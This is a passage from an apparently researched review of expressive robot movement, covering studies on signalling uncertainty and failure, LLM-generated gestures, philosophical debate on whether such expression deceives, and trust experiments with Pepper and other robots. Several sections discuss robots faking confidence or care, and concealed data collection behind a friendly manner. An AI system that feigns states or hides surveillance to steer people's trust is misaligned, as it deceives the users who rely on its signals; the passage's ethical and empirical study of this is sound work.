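| Precision gained on the way | 0.08 | 1.04 |
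| Final precision, confident robot | 1.08 | 2.04 |
| Final precision, unsure robot | 0.58 | 1.54 |
| Cost to confident robot | 3.33 | 2.89 |
| Cost to unsure robot | 4.13 | 3.05 |
| Chance that a confident robot picks this timing | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Chance that an unsure robot picks it | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Observer's probability that the robot is confident | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Even the confident robot would usually stop, because here a stop takes no extra time and greatly improves its estimate, so stopping is only weak evidence of doubt. Moving without a break is fairly strong evidence of confidence, since an unsure robot would rarely risk it. The strength of the evidence depends on λ. At Zhou and colleagues' best-fit value of 12.9, the probability that the robot is confident is more than 0.999 if it moves without a break and just under 0.5 if it stops.

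The fitted model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the average confidence ratings for eight timings. When the researchers fitted the same model to random numbers, the average correlation was 0.3, so the model's flexibility can't explain most of the match. Similar models for weight and naturalness reached 0.93 and 0.90. However, eight points are few for a model with three adjustable numbers, and the best value of the parameter r was the highest the researchers tried, so a higher one might fit better. They also acknowledge that a good correlation doesn't prove that timings optimised with the model would affect people as intended.

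To use the model, a robot would search for the timing that makes the observer most likely to infer a chosen state. The purpose is transparency, but the search works equally well for a state the robot isn't in, so any rule that signals must be honest has to be added separately. In the example, an unsure robot could look more confident by moving without stopping, which would raise the observer's probability that it is confident from 0.44 to 0.74. If the assumptions about its sensors are right, the robot would also finish knowing less, with a precision of 0.58 instead of 1.54. Dragan's thesis explicitly extends the mathematics of legibility to deception.

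### Movement that shows uncertainty

Bector and colleagues designed movements for several kinds of uncertainty. They describe a robot's behaviour by its commitment, which is how far it moves towards or away from its target, and its vigilance, which is how much of its movement goes into looking. For a robot arm, commitment is measured by how fast the hand closes the distance to the target, and vigilance by how fast it circles the target. Combining the two gives approaches, retreats, pauses and sideways probes. The researchers also added a twitch that leaves the hand in place.

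Fifty-five people watched rendered videos of an arm approaching an object in four ways. They first described each video in their own words, then chose from "confident", "curious", "hesitant", "fearful", "none" and "other".

| Intended state | How the arm moved | Viewers who chose that state |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | One pause, no retreat | 47 (85%) |
| Curious | Two pauses, with 20° shifts in viewing angle | 29 (53%) |
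| Hesitant | Five pauses and three slow retreats of 5 cm | 34 (62%) |
| Fearful | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat and a shiver | 38 (69%) |

If people had chosen at random among the six options, about nine would have picked each one. That comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, as Bector and colleagues point out, because viewers saw all four videos together and could work out some answers by elimination. The descriptions people wrote beforehand are better evidence. The most common words were "confident", "curious" and "scared" for three of the videos and "confused" for the hesitant one.

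Some of the errors could matter in practice. Thirteen viewers, about a quarter, took the curious arm for a hesitant one, and 14 took the hesitant arm for a fearful one. Someone working beside the robot should probably leave it alone while it gathers information but step in when it can't decide what to do, so mistaking curiosity for hesitation could lead them to interrupt it needlessly.

Bector and colleagues also changed one feature at a time in 20 comparisons and found a clear preference in 13. A shorter pause made the confident arm look more confident, by 46 votes to 2, which agrees with the cup experiments. But pause length hardly affected how curious an arm looked (24 votes to 22). A pause probably means different things depending on the movements around it, so designers can't assume it always signals doubt.

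The researchers set every value by hand, so the arms' movements did not reflect any real uncertainty. The study shows that people can name the state a movement is meant to convey, but not that they can tell when a robot is really unsure. A viewer could become more confident about the robot without becoming more accurate. Bector and colleagues propose, as future work, computing the movements from the uncertainty estimates of the robot's own vision system. Without that step, the arm would look equally hesitant whether it had a clear view of the object or none.

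### Showing what a robot cannot do

When a robot fails a task, researchers can check whether viewers correctly identify what it was trying to do and why it failed. Kwon and colleagues wanted a robot to show both through its movement. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot's hand has to stay where it is, gripping the cup, so their program moves the elbow, shoulder and base the way the hand would have moved, and the elbow rises.

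The program scores each of these body parts by how far it moves and how well its direction matches the direction that the hand should have taken:

score = distance moved × (cos θ)^k

where θ is the angle between the two directions. With k = 1, an elbow that moves 10 cm at 30° to the right direction scores 8.7 and beats one that moves 7 cm exactly the right way. With k = 3, the value in the user studies, the crooked movement scores 6.5 and loses. The change matters because the k = 1 version made the elbow twist inwards during the lift, which looked exaggerated. In preliminary tests, 60 people preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and another 60 preferred three attempts to one.

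In the main study, 120 people watched a simulated robot fail at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup, pushing an immovable shelf or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements and half saw the robot repeat the failing action. Of those who saw the new movements, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of the others. The new movements helped most in the two shelf-pushing tasks, because touching a shelf reveals little about the robot's goal, while reaching for a cup makes it fairly obvious. People who saw the new movements also ranked the correct cause of the failure higher, although the method can't distinguish a cup that is too heavy from an arm that is too weak.

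This is among the best evidence that expressive movement informs people, because viewers were right more often, not just more impressed. The study's results on trust are harder to interpret. All the viewers then compared the two robots and rated the one with the new movements more trustworthy, a better teammate and more deserving of help, although neither robot had done the task. Defenders of expression can reply that people know better when to rely on a robot whose failures they understand. Kwon and colleagues hoped that people would generalise more accurately about the robot's abilities, but did not test this, for example by asking viewers which other objects the robot could lift.

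The attempt is also staged, although the information it conveys is accurate. Before the elbow rises, the program has already determined that the hand can't move, and raising the elbow has no effect on the cup. Viewers of Apple's lamp noticed something similar.

### What viewers made of Apple's lamp

The lamp comes from a tradition of borrowing techniques from film animation. In *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies*, Schulz, Torresen and Herstad (2019) reviewed 27 studies of these techniques and concluded that the techniques help people understand a robot's intentions and state. Their review included pilot studies and informal evaluations, and they called for research over longer periods.

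Hu and colleagues filmed the lamp doing six tasks, each in a functional and an expressive version. To remind someone to drink, for example, the functional lamp points at a cup, lights it up and speaks. The expressive lamp also pushes the cup towards the person and looks at them. The 21 viewers rated each video from 0 to 100 on six qualities: engagement, intelligence, human-likeness, character, sense of connection and willingness to use the robot. The expressive versions averaged 56.16 and the functional ones 28.77.

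The expressive lamp scored significantly higher on all six qualities in the three social tasks (playing music, conversation and the water reminder), but in the three practical tasks (lighting a photograph, projecting instructions and reporting a failure) the two versions did not differ significantly on intelligence, engagement or willingness to use the robot. The functional lamp didn't move while it played music or talked, so those two tasks compared expressive movement with stillness rather than with plain movement. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The reported test result (t = 19.85) is about what one would get by treating some 756 ratings per version as independent, when they came from the same 21 people. Participants were not asked about trust.

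Viewers' comments support the idea that people interpret any movement. In the failure task, the functional lamp only stretched towards a note it couldn't reach, yet one viewer thought it "seemed to struggle". The expressive lamp hesitated, strained, looked back and shook its head. One person admired its "resilient spirit", while another disliked its attempt to gain momentum because "it seems fake". A third, who believed the lamp had no camera in its head, thought it was only pretending to look at some notes. It did have a camera, though its movements in the videos were pre-recorded. People judge a gesture by what they believe about the machine, so an accurate gesture can fail if they don't know the robot has the ability it implies.

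### Movement from language models

Refining movements by hand, as the lamp's designers did, is too slow for a robot that meets new situations every day, but language models can produce expressive movement from a written description. *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes GenEM, a system by Mahadevan and others in which GPT-4 first writes down how a person would respond in a situation and then turns that into robot behaviour. People who watched videos online found the results comparable to a professional animator's. In other work, GPT-4 chose movements for a four-legged robot from a fixed set, and viewers recognised the intended states better than with random movements and about as well as with movements chosen by people.

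In both cases the model receives the state to express as an instruction. This makes it easy to have any robot express hesitation or curiosity, whether or not the expression corresponds to anything in the robot's actual state.

Pashangpour and colleagues' system, ExpressMM, comes closer to movement that reflects the system's actual state. GPT-5.2 takes in a person's speech and the robot's camera images, then plans a series of actions, such as approaching, waiting or handing something over, and how the robot should move during each one. A second model turns the plan into motor commands, and the person can interrupt at any time. The robot expresses confusion when a request is ambiguous, so at least that movement depends on whether the system has understood the request.

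In a small evaluation, twenty-three engineering students watched a researcher work with the robot, a wheeled base with one arm, and rated it on five-point scales. There was no plainer robot for comparison. The median rating was 4 for how clear the robot's behaviour was and 3 for trust, safety and comfort. The median was also 4 for the statement that the robot clearly communicated when it did not understand a request.

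The students also gave a median of 4 to "I would not trust the robot to safely hold objects" and to a statement that it did not behave predictably. Pashangpour and colleagues interpret the first score as a reservation, but the second as a sign that students found the robot predictable. Unless the researchers scored the two statements in opposite directions, the students were agreeing that the robot was unpredictable while also finding its intentions easy to interpret. This can happen, as with the two cups, because a hand can make its goal clear by moving in a way that nobody expected.

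## The case that expressive movement deceives people about care and sincerity

Critics of social robots, which are built to interact with people as a companion or colleague would, object to movements that express feelings the robot does not have, above all movements that suggest care or regret. Apple's lamp, for example, bounces to show happiness but feels none. Kwon and colleagues' robot, by contrast, raised its elbow because its hand really was stuck.

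Critics argue that in people and animals, a nod, a lean or a slump usually goes with an inner state such as attention, concern or regret. A robot that moves the same way has no such state, or has one that doesn't control the movement. People respond as if the state were there, and they confide in the robot, forgive it or feel that it cares for them. Critics conclude that the robot, or whoever built it, has deceived these people.

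The argument applies whether or not machines can feel. If a robot felt concern but nodded on a timer, its nod would still give the listener no evidence of that concern. Some critics do deny that machines feel, including the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who wrote that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". The philosopher John Danaher quotes this line in *Robot Betrayal* (2020) to disagree with it.

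### Whether deception needs a deceiver

Designers of friendly robots rarely intend to create false beliefs. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception as the intentional creation of false beliefs, and they look for it only where people mistake a robot for a real human or animal. By that standard, Paro, a furry robot seal used in therapy for older people, is not deceptive, since it can comfort someone who knows it is a machine.

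Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot deceives people if its appearance and behaviour lead them to think that it is sentient, understands them or loves them, whatever its makers intended. They give examples of deception without intent. Birds avoid the edible viceroy butterfly because it has the markings of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible. Carers give people with dementia ordinary baby dolls, made for children, to stimulate memories, and many come to believe that the doll is a real baby. Some try to feed it, or would give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

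The example of the dolls supports this broad definition, because the belief is equally false whether or not anyone planned it. But the definition also covers innocent toymakers, so calling a robot deceptive no longer shows that anyone did wrong. Sharkey and Sharkey accept this. They hold that deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, and that developers and sellers share responsibility for harm they should have foreseen.

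Sharkey and Sharkey's case depends on evidence of harm, which is limited. They fear that babies left with robots for long periods would not form secure attachments, and cite children in Romanian orphanages and Harry Harlow's infant monkeys, which had only wire or cloth "mothers". Those infants had lost nearly all contact with a living carer, so they are weak evidence about a child who has parents as well as a robot. Sharkey and Sharkey call the risk speculative, because testing it directly would be unethical.

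Other risks they list are easier to imagine with the machines now on sale. A child may tell a robot friend things that the robot's maker then uses to sell the child something. Relatives may visit an old person less often because a robot seems to meet the person's need for company. In that case the relatives have misread the robot's attentive manner, and the old person needn't believe anything false.

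### Films, magic shows and willing users

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh divides the objection into three claims: that emotional robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be something they are not. He quickly dismisses the first claim. Robots as we know them can't intend anything, and their designers usually want to make communication with the robot easy, not to fool people. Intending to deceive isn't always wrong either, as nobody objects to showing small children films with talking bears.

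Coeckelbergh asks what would make an emotion real in order to judge whether a robot's emotions are unreal. If a real emotion has to come from a living body, a robot's emotions are unreal, but so are those of characters in films and games, which most people happily respond to. If a real emotion has to express an inner self, using this test means assuming that people have one. Coeckelbergh points out that the idea of an inner self is fairly recent in Western thought, and that Buddhism and other Eastern traditions do not rely on it.

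The claim about pretence rests on a duty to see the world as it is. Robert and Linda Sparrow asserted this duty in a 2006 paper on robots in aged care, where they wrote that people feel loved by robots mostly because of delusions. Coeckelbergh replies that a robot can appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and that neither appearance is the only true one. He says an expert who tells contented owners that their experience is an illusion is at least as paternalistic as someone who gives people robots for their own good. He would drop the demand that a robot's emotional display be authentic and ask instead whether it suits its setting.

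The comparison with films works well when people are only enjoying the display, but less well once they act on it. A talking bear in a film behaves the same whoever is watching, and the child has no decision to make about it, whereas a robotic lamp nods at its owner in particular and may go on to recommend a product or remind the owner about medicine. Judging whether a display is appropriate also depends on the facts that Coeckelbergh wanted to set aside. For example, whether a robot watching over a patient can appropriately tilt its head in concern depends on whether it would detect the patient getting worse.

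Coeckelbergh agrees with the Sparrows that using robots to reduce old people's human contact is a moral problem, although he doesn't think deception is the right name for it. He also advises designers who want people's trust to avoid inviting accusations of deception for now, because most people still care about authenticity.

Later, in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) compared machines that create illusions with stage magic, arguing that the designer and the user perform the illusion together, as a magician and an audience do. Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison for people who know something about robots and enjoy working out the trick. They think it fails for small children and older people with cognitive impairments, for whom companies often design companion robots. Magic shows also begin and end at known times, whereas a robotic desk lamp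 performs all day.

Another defence is that people can know what a robot is and not mind. Sharkey and Sharkey themselves report that adults grow attached to robot vacuum cleaners, and even to bomb-disposal robots they steer by remote control. These owners and soldiers can hardly think the machine is fond of them. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that people react emotionally to expressive cues at once, without reasoning about the other's mind, so the reaction doesn't require a false belief.

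If they are right, deception is the wrong word for many reactions to robots, and for much of what Heider and Simmel's students wrote about moving triangles. But in that case, telling owners that a lamp feels nothing won't protect them from reactions that never depended on believing it did.

### States a robot lacks and states it hides

By Danaher's definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a sentence or a gesture, that breaks the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves some further purpose, whether the robot's own or someone else's. The signal usually breaks those expectations by being false or misleading. Danaher then sorts deceptions by what the signal misrepresents.

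| Kind of deception | What the signal misrepresents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Something in the outside world | A medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment |
| Superficial state | A state or ability that the robot lacks | A robot looks concerned but feels nothing |
| Hidden state | A state or ability that the robot has | A robot turns its eyes away while a concealed camera records |

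The example of the averted eyes comes from Margot Kaminski and colleagues. Writers on robot ethics call such uses of humanlike cues "dishonest anthropomorphism", and often apply the phrase to both superficial and hidden states. Danaher wants to keep the two apart, since a robot can pretend to feel without hiding anything, such as a camera, and vice versa.

Danaher also argues that superficial state deception usually isn't deception at all, because behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings. His partner can't inspect his longing for her and can only see whether he acts accordingly. He argues that facts about biology don't override this evidence, since some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else, and nobody treats their feelings as fake. So if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares, in enough of the ways a friend would, people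 are justified in treating the care as genuine. Danaher calls this view ethical behaviourism. It concerns what people are entitled to believe and leaves open what feelings really are.

The comparison between a robot's expressions and a person's is weak because people can have evidence about a robot that they never have about each other. In the videos of Apple's lamp, a recording fully explains why the lamp turned towards a speaker, so the turn is not evidence of interest. Nobody has a comparable explanation of a partner's smile.

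Danaher's own standard is also demanding. He says that painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see, and that people should check whether it can describe their clothes or follow them with its gaze. By the same standard, an attentive nod should count for little unless the robot later acts on what it heard. An owner can make such checks over several months, but someone who has just met the robot can't, and viewers of Schultz and Bülthoff's moving dot formed an impression of life in about three seconds. Danaher accepts that people may jump to conclusions and that malicious actors could exploit this. His theory therefore defends only robots whose whole conduct matches their manner, a much smaller group than robots with a caring manner.

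Danaher is much harsher about hidden states, and describes concealing them as betrayal. He borrows from the philosopher Avishai Margalit a distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship, in which people share a history and owe each other loyalty. A companion robot that laughs with its owner and shares their days can build a thick relation, and sellers advertise some robots for this, including a humanoid that "will love you unconditionally". If such a robot secretly gathers data for a company, it breaks the loyalty that its manner invited. Danaher therefore asks whose motives an expressive robot's signals serve. He names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who writes another man's love letters in Edmond Rostand's play.

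Danaher points out that only someone who takes friendship with a robot seriously can call its spying a betrayal. A critic who thinks all such friendships are fake can still object to the spying, but will find it harder to explain why it is worse than spying by a phone.

### Which deceptions people accept

Rosero and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's categories on the public in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*. Each of 498 people recruited online read one of three short stories, said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, and rated it on two scales.

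| Story | Kind | Approval (−100 to +100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon | External state | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| A robot in a shop, which has no feelings, complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore | Superficial state | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |
| A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest | Hidden state | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |

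People found the comforting lie and the false soreness about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the soreness. The purpose and consequences seem to have mattered more than the deception. Those who defended the lie mostly said that it prevented harm or spared the woman's feelings. The false soreness had a downside, since a colleague took pity on the robot and asked another worker to help her carry the couch. This fits Sharkey and Sharkey's view that harm is what makes deception wrong.

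The results fit Danaher's views less well. Only 22% said that the complaints of soreness were not deceptive. However, readers were told that the robot couldn't have feelings, and Danaher holds that people have no better evidence of feelings than behaviour, so the story doesn't really test his theory. Betrayal of a friendship also can't explain why the filming scored worst, because the guest had only just met the cleaning robot. Readers of the filming story did ask something like the Cyrano question, though, as 111 of 161 said that the owner or manager of the house was being deceptive too.

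Each kind had only one story, so the differences could come from the setting or the stakes. The false soreness was also spoken. A wince or a slumped posture is vaguer than "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow", so people might judge it more leniently or not notice a claim at all.

### Whether movement makes a robot seem sincere

The argument from deception also assumes that people see sincerity, or its absence, in a robot's movements. One of the clearest tests looked for movements that make a partner seem untrustworthy. In 2012, researchers from Northeastern University, MIT and Cornell first had 86 students talk in pairs of strangers for five minutes, face to face or by text chat. Each student then received four tokens, worth $1 if kept and $2 to the partner if given away. If both gave away all their tokens, each left with $8, but a student who kept all four and received four left with $12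 and the partner with nothing.

Students who had talked face to face predicted their partner's gift about 37% more accurately, so something visible or audible must have helped. The researchers recorded 12 kinds of movement and expression in the videos. No single one predicted gifts, but four together did: touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away. The more often students did these things, the fewer tokens they gave. The researchers had chosen this set partly by looking at the same results, so they needed a new test in which only these movements varied. Actors couldn't provide that test because they can't control their small movements precisely enough.

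In one experiment, 64 people each talked for ten minutes with Nexi, a humanoid robot with a movable face, arms and hands. One operator, hidden in another room, supplied Nexi's voice and head movements without knowing which version the participant was seeing, and another controlled its body. Nexi made the four movements with 31 participants and ordinary conversational gestures with the other 33, moving about the same amount overall in both versions. Participants then played the token game with Nexi.

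People who saw the four movements rated Nexi about 0.74 points less trustworthy. People who trusted Nexi less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. Those who saw the movements liked Nexi no less, so the movements didn't simply make it unpleasant.

The effect on money was small. In the study's model, the movements raised distrust by 0.74 points, and each extra point of distrust went with 0.19 fewer tokens given. Through distrust, the movements therefore reduced what Nexi received by about 0.14 of a token out of four (0.74 × 0.19). They had no significant effect by any other route. The experiment varied the movements but not trust itself, so the link between distrust and tokens is only a correlation.

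Even so, the study supports the central step of the deception argument. Among the students, the four movements were associated with a tendency to keep the money. Nexi's movements were scripted and reflected no such tendency, yet people drew a similar conclusion. A company could exploit this by leaving such movements out of a robot whose advice serves the company. But the study compared suspicious gestures with ordinary ones, so it doesn't show that any gesture makes a robot seem more sincere than keeping still would.

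People's beliefs about a robot may matter as well as its movements, since participants in Fallahi and colleagues' study found Pepper more sincere if they thought it was autonomous.

Showing care or regret through movement is harder than critics or designers might expect. Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, showed 100 people online ten-second clips of Reachy Mini, a desktop robot with a mobile head, a turning base and two antennae, but no facial expressions. Viewers chose the emotion they thought it was portraying from a wheel of 20. They recognised anger 82% of the time and sadness 55%, but shame only 2% and love only 1%. When the robot was meant to show love, 76 of the 100 viewers chose a negative emotion. The animations were ready-made, and another designer might convey these emotions more clearly.

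Viewers still formed opinions of the robot's character. They rated it 0.6 points warmer on a seven-point scale when it displayed positive emotions. They also rated it 0.12 points more trustworthy for every ten points more pleasant a display seemed on a 100-point scale. That gain is small, but the clips contained no evidence of honesty. The robot also made wordless sounds in every clip, which may account for some of the effect.

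*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (December 2025), the study of apologies after errors, used a robot that apologised with a face and a voice. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a robot dog that carried an arm, a screen and a speaker. It fetched foam blocks in one task and counted bricks in the other, and in each it was scripted to succeed and then fail. After each failure, the screen showed a sad face while the robot apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. Students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage.

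| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching blocks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

In the fetching task, ratings of warmth and communication recovered to the high 70s, but ratings of competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. The apology seems to have restored affective trust more than cognitive trust, which is reasonable because the robot had apologized but had not shown that it could do the job.

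Every student received the apology, so some of the trust might have come back without it. The sad face and the spoken words always came together, so the study can't separate their effects, and it provides no evidence about bodily movement. To isolate the effect of a gesture, an experimenter would have to keep the words, voice and face the same while the robot either lowered its body or kept still, and include a group that received no apology.

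Some students found human speech odd in a robot with a dog's face. Several who were initially wary of robots said that on a noisy building site they would rather have the mistake fixed immediately than hear an apology. The robot apologised after both of its failures, but the share of students willing to give it another task fell from 90% after the first to 63% after the second.

Their reaction suggests how a robot could apologize sincerely without any claim about feelings. People value regret partly because it makes a repeat of the mistake less likely. If a robot lowered its head only after detecting its error and changing its plan, the gesture would be some evidence that a repeat was less likely. The robot dog's apology provided no such evidence, because its next failure was already scripted.

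## The case that reliability decides trust and expression makes errors costlier

Several students who worked with the apologising robot dog would rather have had the mistake fixed. This fits the view of human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, that people trust a robot mainly because it works and stop trusting it when it fails. Expressive movement makes people more engaged with a robot and changes how they interpret its errors, so an expressive robot may lose more trust than a plain one when it fails.

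Soldiers' experience with two robots suggests why trust depends first on performance. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for doing its job well. A combat robot called SWORD went to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field. Malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, so they didn't trust it to be safe.

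### What the averages show

Hancock and colleagues averaged the results of studies published between 1996 and 2010. They separated a robot's performance, such as its reliability and failure rate, from its attributes, such as personality, human-likeness and distance from the person. Some of the studies reported correlations (r). Others were experiments, which they summarised as d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, later combined 44 studies of how social cues affect trust in robots, and gave a separate figure for movement, such as gestures and smooth paths.

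| Average from | What varied | Studies | Reported effect on trust | Equivalent d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, correlations | Performance | 5 | r = 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Hancock and colleagues, correlations | Attributes | 5 | r = 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Hancock and colleagues, experiments | Performance | 2 | d = 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Hancock and colleagues, experiments | Attributes | 8 | d = 0.47 | 0.47 |
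| Xu and colleagues | Movement | 4 to 8 | r = 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.41 to 0.65 |

The last column converts the correlations to d with the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²). The correlations and experiments agree for performance but differ widely for attributes. The experiments are better evidence of cause, because the experimenter changed the robot and then measured trust. They give effects of 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes, a much smaller gap than the correlations suggest.

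The correlation for performance is also less certain than it looks. Hancock and colleagues give it a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.43, which allows only for chance error within studies. But the five correlations varied widely, with a variance of 0.43, or a standard deviation of about 0.66. An interval that allowed for this would be 0.34 ± 1.96 × 0.66/√5, or roughly −0.24 to 0.92. The two experiments on performance agree closely (0.71 and 0.74), but Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that two is a small number.

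A more basic problem with ranking reliability and expression is that an effect size depends on how much the experimenters changed the robot. A robot that fails half the time will affect trust more than one that fails one time in twenty, and a full set of gestures will affect it more than a single nod. To conclude that reliability matters more than expression, researchers need to vary both in the same experiment, by as much as real robots might differ.

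Later meta-analyses haven't settled which factors affect trust most. The 2021 update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, found significant factors relating to the person, the robot and the context. The earlier analysis had found little evidence that the person's characteristics mattered. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction*, which looks at the risks people take in depending on a robot, recommends improving performance where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. That advice is based on the only one of its two statistical models that gave a significant result, which treated each kind of vulnerability as a separate predictor. Such a model can show that a factor affects trust, but not that it affects trust more than another factor does.

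Xu and colleagues give a range for the effect of movement on trust because four of the eight movement studies reported only that their result was not significant. Counting those four results as zero gives r = 0.20. Leaving them out gives 0.31, but this drops the less favourable half of the evidence. Across all eight studies, the 95% interval for the unweighted average runs from just below zero to 0.27. Social cues of all kinds raised trust more when the robot was physically present, the reverse of what Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively found for mind attribution.

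Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires. Xu and colleagues left out studies that measured trust by behaviour, and Hancock and colleagues found that researchers had mostly asked people about their trust only once, after a single interaction. Averages like these can't show how trust or reliance changes when an expressive robot starts to fail.

### Fifty men and two versions of Pepper

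Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues ran an experiment on this question and published it in *Science Robotics* in July 2026 as *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* has the fullest description of the procedure. Fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, the humanoid robot that Fallahi and colleagues also used. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured as it spoke, nodded, and said things like "uh-huh" while it listened. For the other half, it stayed still. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script.

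According to Drexel University, the two versions said exactly the same things, but Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports only that both drew on the same pools of prepared responses. Either way, the experiment didn't isolate movement, because it compared a set of listening signals that included the sound "uh-huh" with no such signals.

Each man had three interactions with Pepper, which all began with four minutes of conversation about travel, music, food or superpowers, followed by two tasks. In one, he imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items, and Pepper then argued for a different one. In the other, he ranked five paintings by preference, listened to Pepper's critique and could then change the ranking.

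In the first two interactions, Pepper stayed on topic and gave sensible reasons. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons for its choices, interrupted, and asked the man to repeat himself.

The researchers surveyed trust and rapport after each interaction. They also used video to count how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion, which they called its influence. This is reliance but not overreliance, since a preference for one painting over another can't be wrong. They took saliva samples three times to measure oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding. They recorded activity at the front of the brain with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses a forehead sensor to track oxygen levels while the wearer talks and moves. Hasan Ayaz, the senior author, owns a small share in a company that makes such sensors.

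In 2011, Hancock and colleagues had already suggested combining questionnaires with oxytocin and behavioural measures. Ewart de Visser co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent support for the human-factors view.

### What happened when Pepper made errors

Topoglu and colleagues found that errors reduced both trust and influence, and they concluded that reliable performance is the foundation of trust. Influence fell by more than half, according to Drexel University.

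| Result | Expressive Pepper | Still Pepper | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust after errors | Fell | Fell | Main comparison |
| Influence on decisions after errors | Fell | Fell | Main comparison |
| Trust predicted later decisions | Yes | No | Link between measures |
| More activity in prefrontal regions during errors | Yes | No | Exploratory |
| Chain from brain to oxytocin to trust to decisions | Yes | No | Exploratory |

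The first two rows are not enough to establish that expression makes errors more damaging. The expressive robot must also lose more trust than the still one, and the researchers' institutions describe this result differently. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust declined faster and more dramatically with the expressive Pepper. Drexel University reports that trust dropped sharply for both robots alike, and that they differed in whether the loss of trust carried through to decisions. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, write that errors did damage with or without expression, and that expression changed how people's brains handled the errors.

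Even if errors reduce trust in an expressive robot more than in a still one, people won't necessarily end up trusting it less. Suppose trust in the expressive robot fell from 80 to 50 on a 100-point scale, while trust in the still robot fell from 70 to 50. The errors would have erased the expressive robot's earlier advantage. A designer who cared about trust would have reason to prefer the still robot only if trust in the expressive one fell below 50.

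A person is right to stop following a robot that has begun to argue illogically. The lost influence is a problem for a company that wants people to follow its robot, but it protects the person receiving the advice. If expression did make people react more strongly to errors, it would reduce overreliance, although *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), an experiment with a robot dog, points the other way. The stronger reaction would harm users if they kept refusing good advice after the robot was repaired. The main experiment can't show whether this happens, because the errors came in the last interaction.

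### From the brain to the decision

The exploratory results concern two regions at the front of the brain. Ayaz and colleagues describe the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex as monitoring uncertainty and broken norms, and the medial prefrontal cortex as helping people work out what others intend. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in both regions and became more closely coupled. Closer coupling predicted higher oxytocin, higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, and lower trust predicted less influence. The researchers found this chain only with the expressive robot, and interpret it as a sign that people treated that robot's errors as social violations, like rudeness from another person, and the still robot's errors as glitches.

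Frank Krueger, one of the lead researchers, calls these analyses exploratory. Several brain signals, a hormone, surveys and decisions can be linked in many possible chains, and some will appear by chance. To confirm this one, researchers would have to predict it before running a new experiment.

Finding a significant link in one group but not the other is also weaker evidence of a difference than it sounds. Suppose trust correlated with decisions at 0.5 among 25 men with the expressive robot and at 0.2 among 25 with the still one. The first correlation would be significant (p = 0.01) and the second would not (p = 0.34). But a direct test of the difference between them would give p = 0.25, so the data would be compatible with the same link in both groups.

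Inferring a social violation from activity in a brain region is also uncertain, because the same region takes part in many kinds of thinking. In a doctoral dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, Topoglu (2026) found that when people worked with a robot on mental tasks, prefrontal activity was higher with the robot that performed well. Topoglu's explanation is that teamwork towards a goal engages people, while a social setting leads them to notice errors. If so, high activity can accompany either growing or falling trust.

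Oxytocin rose as trust fell, which surprised the researchers. Drexel University reports that it rose with both versions of Pepper. Topoglu and colleagues found that the link between higher oxytocin and lower trust was strongest when the expressive robot made errors, and they suggest that the hormone made people more alert to a partner who was breaking the rules.

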